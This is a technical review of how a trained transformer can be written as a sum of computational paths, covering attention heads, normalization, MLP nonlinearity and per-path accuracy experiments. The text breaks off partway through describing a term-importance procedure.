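# Isolating individual computational paths in a trained transformer: methods, confounds and what per-path accuracy shows

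## Transformers, attention heads and the residual stream

Path isolation is a method for studying a trained transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with a bypass that carries its input forward unchanged. Information can therefore take many routes from input to output, some through most of the layers and some through hardly any. In a network with only attention layers, ignoring normalization, the output is the sum of the contributions from these routes. Path isolation computes one or more terms of that sum, discards the rest and tests how well the chosen terms predict on their own.

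Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, isolated paths in three small networks and found that short paths alone predict fairly well, while long ones do hardly better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. If that is right, much of the depth in these models is wasted. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, describe the same possibility. Stacking layers lets a network compute in sequence, but training might leave that ability largely unused, with each layer making a correction that barely depends on the others. Isolating paths also has a practical use, because researchers who study how networks work internally would like to examine one path without the others. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of that research, describe the transformer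 as a large collection of "relatively independent computational paths".

The two questions are how well each path performs alone and what that performance shows about the whole network. The answers depend largely on what "relatively" means, and to understand why, we need to know what a path carries.

### Vectors and attention heads

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word; in other tasks it may be a letter or a point in the plane. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, whose numbers the network learned in training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, used vectors of 512 numbers and added to each one a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. Stacking the vectors for all $n$ tokens as rows gives a matrix $X$,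 and all later steps operate on this matrix.

The attention head is the most important operation here. In the notation of Dong and colleagues, it turns $X$ into $PXW$ if we omit the constant bias terms.

$P$ is the attention pattern, an $n \times n$ table of weights that mixes positions. Row $i$ gives how much each position contributes to the head's output at position $i$. The weights are never negative, and each row sums to one. If the third row is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the head's output at position three weights the first token's vector by 0.1, the second's by 0.7 and the third's by 0.2.

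$W$ transforms the vector at each position separately and in the same way. It is the product of two learned matrices. The value matrix maps the vector down to a smaller size, and the output matrix maps it back to full width. Since $P$ multiplies from the left and $W$ from the right, the two operations can be applied in either order. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the choice of tokens to move information from is therefore completely separable from what information the head moves.

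$W$ is fixed after training, but the model computes the pattern $P$ for each input from queries and keys. Two more learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query and a key. The score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep the scores moderate. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their sum, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. In models that generate text, a mask sets the weight of all later positions to zero so that a prediction can't use words that come after it.

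A head is not a linear operation, because $P$ itself depends on $X$. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that makes it linear, in which the network runs twice on the same input and the second run reuses all the attention patterns recorded in the first. With this frozen attention, the output of an attention-only network is a linear function of its input tokens (again leaving normalization aside). With recomputed attention, each head calculates its pattern from whatever it receives, even if that is only a fragment of its usual input. The same isolated path can give quite different results under frozen and recomputed attention.

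### Layers, the residual stream and the readout

An attention layer contains several heads, eight in the 2017 design. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the heads' outputs and multiplied the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding the results. Heads in the same layer therefore contribute separate terms to a sum, which makes it possible to speak of a path through a single head.

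A skip connection carries a layer's input around the layer, where it is added to the layer's output. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it consists of the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skip connections as still the backbone of large language models, though several recent models carry a handful of parallel streams that each layer combines in learned proportions. In such a model, the definition of a path would also have to specify a stream. Dong and colleagues worked with models that have a single residual stream.

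Ordinary transformers alternate attention with multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. An MLP takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as setting all negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, by the count of Elhage and colleagues, and they make it hard to split a network into paths. Suppose that 3 arrives at the zeroing step by one path and −2 by another. Applying the step to each number and adding the results gives 3, while applying it to their sum gives 1. Because the step doesn't preserve sums, there is no unique way to divide the 1 between the two paths. Only networks without MLPs can therefore be written cleanly as a sum of paths.

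Layer normalization causes a milder version of the same problem. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is harmless, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. But the standard deviation is computed from the whole residual stream, so every component that adds to the stream changes the divisor for all the others. The original 2017 transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that modern models normalize only the input to each block. The stream therefore stays a plain sum until the end.

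In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how much error this division can introduce. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, they estimated the head's effect on the score of the correct next token while holding the divisor at its value in the full run. They then measured the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and letting the divisor change. The estimates were off by about 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, the error fell to zero. The fine-tuned models predicted nearly as well as the originals (GPT-2 XL's loss rose by about 0.03), which suggests that normalization helps prediction far less than it interferes with estimating each head's effect.

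In the last step, the readout normalizes the final residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix to produce one score, or logit, for each possible answer. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The readout is linear apart from the normalization, so the network's scores are the sum of the scores from its parts. A component's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the scores without passing through later components.

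### Four routes through a small network

A path is a choice, at every layer, of one attention head or the skip connection, leading from input to output. Its length is the number of heads on it; skipped layers do not count. The smallest useful case has two layers with one head each and no MLPs, and it has four paths:

- The direct path skips both layers and has length zero. It takes each token's embedding straight to the readout.
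- The head-1 path goes through the head in layer 1 and skips layer 2. Its length is one.
- The head-2 path skips layer 1 and goes through the head in layer 2. Its length is also one.
- The two-head path goes through both heads and has length two.

Elhage and colleagues call a path through two attention heads a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern and transforming matrix, which are the products of the two heads' patterns and matrices, respectively.

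Suppose the input is "the old red" and both heads put all their attention weight on the previous position. At "red", the direct path delivers "red", the head-1 path delivers "old" as transformed by head 1, and the head-2 path delivers "old" as transformed by head 2. The two-head path delivers "the", which head 1 copied to the position of "old" and head 2 copied from there to "red". Something like this may happen in real models. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but saw none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because virtual heads already carry information across that distance.

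The example simplifies by specifying the attention patterns in advance. In a trained network, head 2 computes its queries and keys from the residual stream after head 1 has added to it. So although the head-2 path skips head 1, its frozen attention pattern still depends on head 1's output.

Kim and Lim measured how strongly each layer depends on the one before it. They compared what a layer adds to the residual stream when the previous layer is active with what it adds when the previous layer passes its input through unchanged, then expressed the size of the difference relative to the later layer's actual output. Across seven language models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, each model's average ratio was between 0.30 and 0.43 at the start of training, or at the earliest version available, and between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end. This is strong evidence that trained layers depend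 on one another, but because the measurement covers whole layers, including MLPs, it does not show how much of the dependence runs through attention patterns.

### Accuracy, and three questions about a part

Per-path accuracy is the share of correct predictions when the readout receives only the isolated path or set of paths. Dong and colleagues count it token by token, scoring the label the network assigns at each position. The accuracy means little without a chance level for comparison. For random yes-or-no labels, guessing gets half of them right. When one label is more common, always predicting that label does better. If 70% of the points in a dataset carry the same label, for example, this method reaches an accuracy of 0.7 without using the input. Dong and colleagues used such a majority-class predictor as the baseline for one of their three tasks, in which the labels were unevenly distributed.

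An accuracy above chance shows that a path carries usable information about the answer. A path is sufficient if it alone is enough for a correct prediction, and necessary if the prediction fails without it. Its additive contribution is how much it adds to the score of the correct answer. These properties are easy to confuse, and simple arithmetic shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a network without normalization chooses between a right and a wrong label. Two of its paths each add 2 points to the right label's lead, the other paths add nothing, and the readout has a fixed offset that favours the wrong label. If the offset is 3 points, the full network answers correctly by a margin of 1, but either path alone falls short by 1. An experimenter who isolated the paths one at a time would find both useless, although the network needs both to answer correctly. If the offset is 1 point, each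 path still adds 2 points, but either one is now sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same two situations as an AND gate and an OR gate, and warn that neither sufficiency nor necessity implies the other. In real transformers, a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like an AND gate, and backup heads, which become active when another head fails, behave like an OR gate.

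Path isolation tests sufficiency, and similar tests work with larger parts of a model. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, sets every component to zero except a chosen subset and checks whether the behaviour survives. The more common experiment removes one component and keeps the rest, which provides evidence about necessity. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that when removing a group of components changes a model's behaviour, this establishes an effect of that particular removal on the prompts tested, but does not yet show that the behaviour is located only in those components.

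In large models too, a component's additive contribution can differ from how much the model needs it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a language model with 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they measured how much it added directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell when they swapped the layer's output for one from a different prompt. In most layers the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though the swap also disrupted the input to every later layer. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss.

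## Writing a trained network as a sum of paths

The four routes through the two-layer network are the smallest case of a general formula. Dong and colleagues derived it for attention-only networks of any depth, and Elhage and colleagues, who credit them, use the same structure to study language models. The derivation only requires multiplying out brackets. It is harder to see what the formula holds fixed and what happens to it in a network with normalization and MLPs.

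### Unrolling the layers

Let $X^l$ be the residual stream after layer $l$, with $X^0 = X$. Each layer has $H$ heads, and head $h$ in layer $l$ has the attention pattern $P_h^l$ and the matrix $W_h^l$. Leaving biases aside for a moment, the layer computes

$$X^l = X^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} P_h^l X^{l-1} W_h^l .$$

The lone $X^{l-1}$ term is the skip connection. Dong and colleagues treat it as an extra head, number 0, whose pattern $P_0$ and matrix $W_0$ are both the identity, so each position attends only to itself and its vector stays the same. The layer then becomes a single sum over $h = 0, 1, \dots, H$.

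Now start at the last layer $L$ and replace $X^{L-1}$ by its own sum, then $X^{L-2}$ by its sum, and so on down to the input. Each replacement puts one more pattern to the left of $X$ and one more matrix to the right. Multiplying everything out gives

$$X^L = \sum_{h_1, \dots, h_L} \left(P_{h_L}^L \cdots P_{h_1}^1\right) X \left(W_{h_1}^1 \cdots W_{h_L}^L\right) + \mathbf{1}b^\top .$$

Each sequence $h_1, \dots, h_L$ is a path, and its term in the sum is the output of that path.

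The last part, $\mathbf{1}b^\top$, collects the biases of all layers and adds the same vector $b$ at every position. Each bias starts out identical at every position. When a later head mixes positions, the result is still the same at every position, because each row of the head's pattern sums to one and the head is averaging identical vectors. The biases' contribution therefore does not depend on the input. An experimenter who isolates a path still has to decide whether to add $b$ back, since a constant offset can change the predicted label when two labels have close scores.

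Elhage and colleagues include the embedding and output matrices in each term, so that it runs from the tokens to the output scores. This makes short paths easy to interpret. The path of length zero uses only the current token, so it can supply only statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one head can also use an earlier token, but with limited flexibility. In one-layer models, a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

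### The two-layer case in full

With two layers and one head in each, the first layer gives $X^1 = X + P_1XW_1$. Putting this into the second layer gives

$$X^2 = X^1 + P_2X^1W_2 = X + P_1XW_1 + P_2XW_2 + P_2P_1XW_1W_2 .$$

Suppose there are two tokens and each vector is a single number, with $X$ equal to 2 at position one and 4 at position two. At position one, both heads attend only to that position, and at position two they split their attention evenly between the two positions. Let $W_1 = 2$ and $W_2 = 0.5$. The first head averages to get 2 and 3, doubles these to 4 and 6, and adds them to the stream, which becomes 6 and 10. The second head averages the new stream to get 6 and 8, halves these to 3 and 4, and adds them, so the final stream is 9 and 14.

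| Path | Length | Term | Position one | Position two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | $X$ | 2 | 4 |
| Head 1 only | 1 | $P_1XW_1$ | 4 | 6 |
| Head 2 only | 1 | $P_2XW_2$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both heads | 2 | $P_2P_1XW_1W_2$ | 2 | 2.5 |
| Sum | | | 9 | 14 |

At position two, the second head adds 4 to the stream, of which 1.5 comes from the path that skips the first head and 2.5 from the path through both heads. A head's direct contribution is thus the sum of the contributions from every path that ends with that head.

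A bias of 1 in the first layer would add 1 at each position, plus another 0.5 through the second head. The total of 1.5 is the same at both positions, as the general argument implies.

### How many paths there are

A path of length $l$ goes through one of $H$ heads in each of $l$ layers and skips the rest of the $L$ layers. There are $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ such paths, and $(H+1)^L$ paths of all lengths. Dong and colleagues tested three six-layer networks, two with two heads per layer and one with three.

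| Path length | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads per layer | 1 | 12 | 60 | 160 | 240 | 192 | 64 | 729 |
| Three heads per layer | 1 | 18 | 135 | 540 | 1,215 | 1,458 | 729 | 4,096 |

Most paths are long. In the two-head networks, 68% of paths go through four or more heads, and fewer than 2% go through exactly one. The average path goes through $LH/(H+1)$ heads, which is 4 here. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads, the average path goes through 95 heads, and about 37% of paths go through a head in every layer.

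Dong and colleagues suggest that models whose paths are overwhelmingly long may be less efficient. They note that DistilBERT and MobileBERT, two language models designed to be small, have some of the most varied path lengths. The count of paths is weak evidence for this, because it depends only on the number of layers and heads and doesn't measure how much the paths of each length add to the output. If we replace every head with two heads that have the same attention pattern, and divide the original matrix between them so that $W = W' + W''$, the network computes exactly what it did before. But in a six-layer network with two heads per layer, this change raises the number of paths from 729 to 15,625 and their average length from 4 to 4.8.

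### What the sum holds fixed

The matrices $W$ on a path are the same for every input, so their product needs to be computed only once. The attention patterns depend on the input and, as with head 2 in the earlier example, even on heads that the path skips. The formula is therefore exact for each input when the patterns come from the full network's run on that input. If the patterns are recomputed for each path, the path outputs are not guaranteed to sum to the full network's output.

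In a network with six layers and two heads per layer, the residual stream entering the last layer is a sum of $3^5 = 243$ paths. The last layer's queries and keys are both computed from all of these paths, so, ignoring normalization, each attention score before the softmax is a sum over $243^2 = 59{,}049$ pairs of paths. Elhage and colleagues expand the scores of a two-layer network in this way. The expansion can't be continued through the softmax, because the exponential of a sum is not the sum of the exponentials.

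*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) splits the effect of a small change in the input to an attention layer into two parts. If $V$ stands for the vectors that the pattern $P$ mixes, then

$$\delta(PV) = (\delta P)V + P(\delta V).$$

The part with $\delta P$ comes from attending to different positions, and the part with $\delta V$ comes from moving different content. Freezing attention keeps only the part with $\delta V$. Dong and colleagues call their paths "weakly-interdependent", but the theorem does not bound the size of the part it leaves out.

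Freezing also works for whole language models. *TensorLens* (2026) writes a complete transformer, including normalization and biases, as a chain of tensor transformations. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) differentiates the output of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 while treating certain intermediate values as constants. For a given input, the resulting matrices reproduce the model's output with an error of about one part in a million, which the ordinary derivative does not. This is a good check on the algebra, but each set of matrices applies to only one input, so the matrices don't show what the model would compute if part of that input were missing.

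### Normalization as a rescaling of paths

Layer normalization fits into the sum only as a rescaling that changes with the input. Dong and colleagues absorb it into the matrices by replacing $W$ with $WD^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with one standard deviation for each vector entry, computed across all tokens. Layer normalization in transformers uses one standard deviation per token, so the division belongs on the left, with the attention pattern. In a model that normalizes the input to each block, a head that gives token $j$ the weight $P_{ij}$ in effect gives it $P_{ij}/\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is that token's standard deviation. We can still write the network as a sum over paths if we freeze these divisors too, but the rescaled rows no longer sum to one, and the biases no longer combine into a single constant.

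Elhage and colleagues describe the divisors as a variable reweighting of the paths, and warn that this makes it hard to compare paths through different layers. Comparing paths of different lengths is harder still, because a path is divided once for every head it goes through. If every divisor were 2, normalization would divide a path of length one by 2 and a path of length four by 16, before the readout divides both again. Training may have made the weights larger to compensate, so judging the size of a path's term requires both the weights and the divisors.

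Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by changing the model. In each normalization they replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they replaced one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between, for a total of 300 steps in the smallest GPT-2 and 800 in the largest. A small gap in loss remained even after further fine-tuning. The largest model also had extremely high loss on a very small number of texts, which raised its average loss on one standard collection to 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the medians were close. Path sums in these models need no frozen divisors, but the results apply to fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, and these still contain MLPs.

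### Why MLPs break the sum

It is tempting to treat an MLP as just another head. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ with skip connections, this would give

$$x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)),$$

with one term for each of four paths. What the network computes is $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$, and the two agree in general only if $f_2$ preserves sums. Take the numbers from the earlier example, with $x = 3$ and $f_1(x) = -2$, and let $f_2$ be the ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. The network's output is $3 - 2 + 1 = 2$. The four-path formula gives $3 - 2 + 3 + 0 = 4$.

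We can divide the ReLU's output of 1 between the 3 and the −2 in several ways, all of which add up to 1. In the full run the ReLU lets its input through, so freezing it in that state gives shares of 3 and −2. Adding the −2 first and the 3 second gives the −2 a share of 0 and the 3 a share of 1. Running each number separately gives 3 and 0, with a remainder of −2 that belongs to neither.

One option is to stop expanding paths at each MLP. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) does this for a transformer with two attention blocks and two MLPs. Counting the output layer as a fifth block, the blocks have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 incoming connections, one from the embedding and one from each earlier block, for a total of 15. With its attention pattern given, the second attention block can pass on each of its three inputs separately, which raises the number of inputs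 to the second MLP from four to six and to the output layer from five to seven. The MLPs merge their inputs, so they cannot do this. The result is an exact map of which block feeds which, but it does not assign a share of the output to each complete path from input to output.

### Expanding nonlinear blocks

Another approach is to approximate each nonlinear block by something that does preserve sums. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, consider blocks of the form $z + \lambda F_i(z)$, where $\lambda$ is a number that scales down what each block adds. They prove that stacking $n$ of them gives

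$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F_j'(z)F_i(z) + O(\lambda^3).$$

The term for two blocks is the derivative of the later block, taken at the original input, times the output of the earlier block. This generally differs from $F_j(F_i(z))$. In the ReLU example with $\lambda = 1$, the derivative at 3 is 1, so the formula gives the ReLU's output as $3 + 1 \times (-2) = 1$, which is correct. If the earlier block had returned −4, the formula would give −1 instead of the true value, 0, because the derivative at 3 does not reflect the kink at zero. Terms for three or more blocks involve higher derivatives and quickly become hard to interpret. Ordinary transformers have $\lambda = 1$, so the theorem does not ensure that those terms are small.

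Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, developed a more flexible procedure. A jet of order $k$ is a Taylor series cut off after the $k$-th power, and its centre is the point around which the series expands. To split $f(x_1 + x_2)$, they take $x_1$ and $x_2$ as centres, choose weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to one, and write

$$f(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 J^kf(x_1) + w_2 J^kf(x_2) + \delta .$$

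Here $J^kf(x_1)$ is the jet around $x_1$, evaluated at $x_1 + x_2$, and $\delta$ is the remainder. At order zero, the jets are $f(x_1)$ and $f(x_2)$. In a network with two blocks, $f$ is the second block, $x_1$ is the embedding and $x_2$ is the output of the first block. Expanding the readout in the same way gives four complete paths, and doing this for $L$ blocks gives $2^L$.

With centres 3 and −2 and equal weights, the order-zero expansion of the ReLU gives $(3 + 0)/2 = 1.5$, so the remainder is −0.5. At order one, the tangent at 3 gives the correct value of 1 and the tangent at −2 gives 0, so the average is 0.5 and the remainder is +0.5. Higher orders don't change the remainder, because the ReLU is straight on both sides of its kink. Chen and colleagues assume smooth functions, which excludes the ReLU, but they also conclude that, in general, the remainder need not vanish as the order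 grows.

Tuning the weights can shrink the expansion's error. Weights of 1/3 and 2/3 make the order-zero expansion of the example exact. But tuned weights depend on the input and on the output that the expansion is supposed to explain. At order one and above, each jet also uses the full sum, so a path's term depends on more than what flows along that path. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that expansions are not unique and present them as ways to rewrite a network rather than approximate it. In several GPT models, their expansions on average closely matched the direction of the real output scores over 100 sentences. However, those expansions started from the streams or block outputs of the full run, so they did not test the complete set of $2^L$ paths.

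The complete set does exist for gradients, as Chen and colleagues point out in a footnote. The derivative of a stack of blocks is a product of matrices, one for each block, and each is the identity plus that block's own derivative. Such a product multiplies out exactly. For a single layer with attention derivative $A$ and MLP derivative $M$, *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* gives the four terms as

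$$(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv,$$

where $v$ is a small change in the input. The forward output unrolls directly into only $L + 1$ terms, the embedding and what each block adds to it. Exponentially many gradient paths therefore describe how the output responds to small changes. They do not divide the output itself.

### Whether a single path is the right unit

Even in an attention-only network, where the terms do add up, it is debatable whether a single term is useful to study. Each term has a definite formula, and a mechanism inside the network might consist of just a few terms. But paths share heads and influence one another's attention patterns, unlike the members of an ordinary ensemble, which work independently. Removing one path's contribution can therefore change another's.

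Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, propose interactions between blocks as the unit instead. They studied ResNets, image classifiers built from blocks with skip connections, and switched the blocks off in every possible combination. This gave 256 versions of an 8-block network, and they ran each one on 10,000 images. Summing the outputs of all versions gave scores about 79 times too large. Rescaling the sum does not help, because the sum's top choice matched the full network's for only 0.6% of images.

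Some overcounting is inevitable. With two blocks switched on, even a purely linear network delivers four paths and not one. Yan and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each combination everything that smaller combinations already account for. If $v_{12}$ is the output with blocks 1 and 2 switched on, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the outputs with one of them on, and $v_0$ is the output with neither, the interaction of the two blocks is

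$$v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_0 .$$

In a linear network, the interaction between two blocks is exactly the output of the path through both. In the ReLU example, the interaction between the two numbers is the −2 that belonged to neither. The interactions sum to the full output whatever the network computes, so the exact fit is not evidence that they are natural parts of the computation.

The sizes of the interactions are more informative. Measured by squared size, the interactions peaked at combinations of 5 blocks in the network with 8 blocks, and 10 blocks in a network with 16. Combinations of 4 and 8 blocks, respectively, are the most numerous, so the number of combinations may explain much of the peak. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that these networks work mainly through small groups of blocks. Whether it carries over to transformers is an open question.

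Approximating an MLP with a polynomial makes the interactions between paths explicit. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) derived formulas for the polynomial that best fits an MLP when its inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a quadratic accounted for over 95% of the variance in the outputs. But a quadratic does not preserve sums either. If two paths contribute $a$ and $b$, then $(a + b)^2$ contains the cross term $2ab$, which depends on both paths.

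*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) uses transformers that are polynomials by design and perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks. Their attention multiplies two patterns together and leaves out the softmax. Each pattern uses the stream twice and the values use it once, so the output is a polynomial of degree five in the stream. If the stream is the sum of two paths, the output expands into $2^5 = 32$ products. This expansion is exact without freezing anything, but 30 of the products involve both paths, and isolating one path requires deciding how to treat them.

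## Isolating paths and measuring their accuracy

Each path's term in the sum has the same shape as the full residual stream, so the readout can turn it into predictions without retraining. Dong and colleagues used this to score paths of one length at a time. Elhage and colleagues instead added paths from shortest to longest and recorded how much each addition improved a language model's predictions.

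### Three small tasks

Dong and colleagues trained a separate six-layer network for each of three tasks. Every task asks for a label at each token.

In the memorization task, the network learns a random yes-or-no label for each token in 500 English sentences of 128 tokens, 64,000 labels in all. Because the labels follow no rule, a network can score well above chance (0.5) only on the sentences it was trained on, yet Dong and colleagues describe all their accuracies as test-set accuracies.

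In the sorting task, the network receives eight letters, drawn at random with repeats from an alphabet of ten, and outputs each letter's place in alphabetical order. The training set has 1,000 sequences and the test set 200.

In the convex hull task, the network receives ten random points in a unit square and decides whether each one lies on the hull, the outline a rubber band would form around the whole set. Dong and colleagues shift the points by a random amount, typically about the width of the square, so a point's coordinates alone are of little use in deciding whether it is on the hull. They trained this network on 10,000 sets of points.

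| Task | Heads per layer | Vector width | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of length-one paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 2 | 250 | 0.5 | above 0.8 |
| Sorting | 2 | 48 | 0.125 | above 0.6 |
| Convex hull | 3 | 84 | about 0.6 | above 0.65 |

A random guess at a letter's position is right one time in eight. Out of ten random points in a square, just under six lie on the hull on average, so always answering yes gives an accuracy of about 0.6.

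### Scoring a random sample of paths

The procedure runs after training and leaves the weights alone:

1. Train the network as usual, with all heads active.
2. Choose a path length and draw a random set of paths of that length.
3. Compute the output of each path, that is, its term in the sum over paths.
4. Add up these outputs, normalize the sum and read a label from it at every token.
5. Compare the labels with the correct ones.

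Dong and colleagues did this for sets of several sizes and reported the average and standard deviation over five repetitions. For comparison, they also plotted the accuracy of the full network and of a naive classifier.

Accuracy fell as paths got longer in all three tasks. Length-one paths reached the scores in the table, while the longer paths were "not much better than a random guess". The gap between short and long paths was smallest in the convex hull task, where the scores of long paths also varied more between repetitions. Dong and colleagues saw the same trend with other model sizes and, for sorting, with other alphabets and sequence lengths.

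The three results for length-one paths differ in strength. In the convex hull task, the paths may beat a constant answer by only about five percentage points. The sorting result is much stronger. A guesser that saw only one of the eight letters and always chose the most likely position for it, such as first for an "a", would be right about 40% of the time. The length-one paths score above 60%, so they must carry information about the other letters.

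The same calculation casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' explanation of the direct path's score. They found that the path contains no useful information about any of the tasks, and suggest that this is because it does not use the rest of the sequence. This makes sense for the convex hull task, but in the sorting task the direct path carries a letter's own identity, which is enough to raise accuracy from 12.5% to 40%. A path can therefore score far below what its input would allow, perhaps because the readout learned to use it only in combination with other paths.

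Using all the heads at once in training does not guarantee that isolation is fair to every path. Dong and colleagues argue that it does, by "ensuring that each path learns to its full effectiveness". But training rewards the network when the sum of all paths gives the right answer, not when one path gives it alone. A long path that corrects a common error of the short ones would help the network but look useless in isolation.

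They nevertheless conclude that the transformer "relies almost exclusively on short paths" and behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. They add that long paths contain unused capacity, which designers might recover by preventing rank collapse, the convergence of all token representations to the same vector. The experiment is good evidence that short paths carry much of the information needed for these tasks. It does not show whether the networks also need their long paths, because it did not remove any paths from an otherwise intact network.

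### What the published procedure leaves open

Three details of the procedure could change the accuracies, and Dong and colleagues do not specify them.

The most important question is whether attention is frozen or recomputed. The formula for a path's output contains the full network's attention patterns, which suggests that they were recorded and reused. But the paper also says that the procedure "isolates the weights involved", and it describes each path as a deep network with a single head per layer. Taken literally, this would mean running that network by itself, with each head computing its attention pattern from the input it receives along the path. If attention is frozen, a short path still benefits from patterns that the whole network helped to compute. If it is recomputed, each head after the first on a path receives an input unlike any it received in training, and a longer path has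 more such heads.

It is also unclear whether the trained networks contained MLPs. Dong and colleagues call them transformers, a word they use elsewhere in the paper for networks with MLPs. But the formula has no term for MLPs, and the only sizes given are the number of layers, the number of heads and the vector width. If the networks had MLPs, the experimenters must have left them out or applied them to each path separately. Leaving them out would remove part of what the network learned, while applying them separately would give them inputs unlike those they were trained on. Dong and colleagues raise the second problem about another of their experiments, in which they removed the skip connections from pretrained models.

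"Normalized sum" could mean dividing by the number of paths, rescaling the sum to some standard size, or applying the network's final layer normalization. Suppose the sum of 12 paths gives the correct label a lead of 2 points, and the readout has a fixed offset of 1 point against that label, so the prediction is correct. Dividing the sum by 12 reduces the lead to 0.17, which is less than the offset, and the prediction becomes wrong. If the readout has no offset, dividing doesn't change the prediction.

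Dong and colleagues published their code, so a replication could copy these choices from it. Running the experiment under each combination of choices would be more informative, because it would show whether accuracy still declines with path length.

### Summing all paths of one length

If attention is frozen, there is no need to sample. Let $M(l,k)$ be the sum of the outputs of all paths that have gone through exactly $k$ heads by the end of layer $l$. Each of these paths either skipped layer $l$, and already had $k$ heads, or went through one of the heads in layer $l$, and had $k-1$ heads before. Therefore

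$$M(l,k) = M(l-1,k) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} P_h^l\, M(l-1,k-1)\, W_h^l ,$$

starting from $M(0,0) = X$ and $M(0,k) = 0$ for all other $k$. After the last layer, $M(L,k)$ is the sum of all paths of length $k$.

Applied to the earlier numerical example, in which the input was 2 at position one and 4 at position two, the recurrence gives these sums:

| | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
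| After layer 1 | (2, 4) | (4, 6) | (0, 0) |
| After layer 2 | (2, 4) | (5, 7.5) | (2, 2.5) |

The middle entry in the last row is the sum of (4, 6), from the path that skips layer 2, and (1, 1.5), from the path that skips the first head and goes through the second. The three entries in that row add up to the full output of (9, 14).

In a six-layer network with two heads per layer, computing all 729 paths separately takes 2,916 head applications, while the recurrence takes 42 and an ordinary run takes 12. In general, the recurrence takes $(L+1)/2$ times as many head applications as an ordinary run of an $L$-layer network, or about 48 times as many with 96 layers. This works because paths that reach the same layer after passing through the same number of heads can share all later computation. They can't share it if attention is recomputed, because each path would then give the later heads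 different attention patterns.

The average output of a random sample of paths of length $k$ estimates $M(L,k)$ divided by the number of such paths. The recurrence gives this average exactly, so the comparison between lengths no longer depends on how many paths the experimenter drew. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) points out that removing a head from an attention-only model with frozen patterns is the same as subtracting every term that contains it. The difference between the recurrence's results with and without a head is therefore that head's share of the output at each path length.

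The recurrence also works with normalization if the experimenter freezes the divisors along with the patterns. Computing the exact sum over paths removes sampling noise, but the sum can still be hard to interpret when the readout was trained on paths of all lengths together.

### Adding paths from short to long

Elhage and colleagues developed a related procedure, term importance analysis, to check whether paths through two heads matter in a two-layer attention-only language model. They measured loss instead of accuracy. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. It is more sensitive than accuracy because it changes even when the model's top choice stays the same.

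Their algorithm runs the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save the output of each head, but add zero to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
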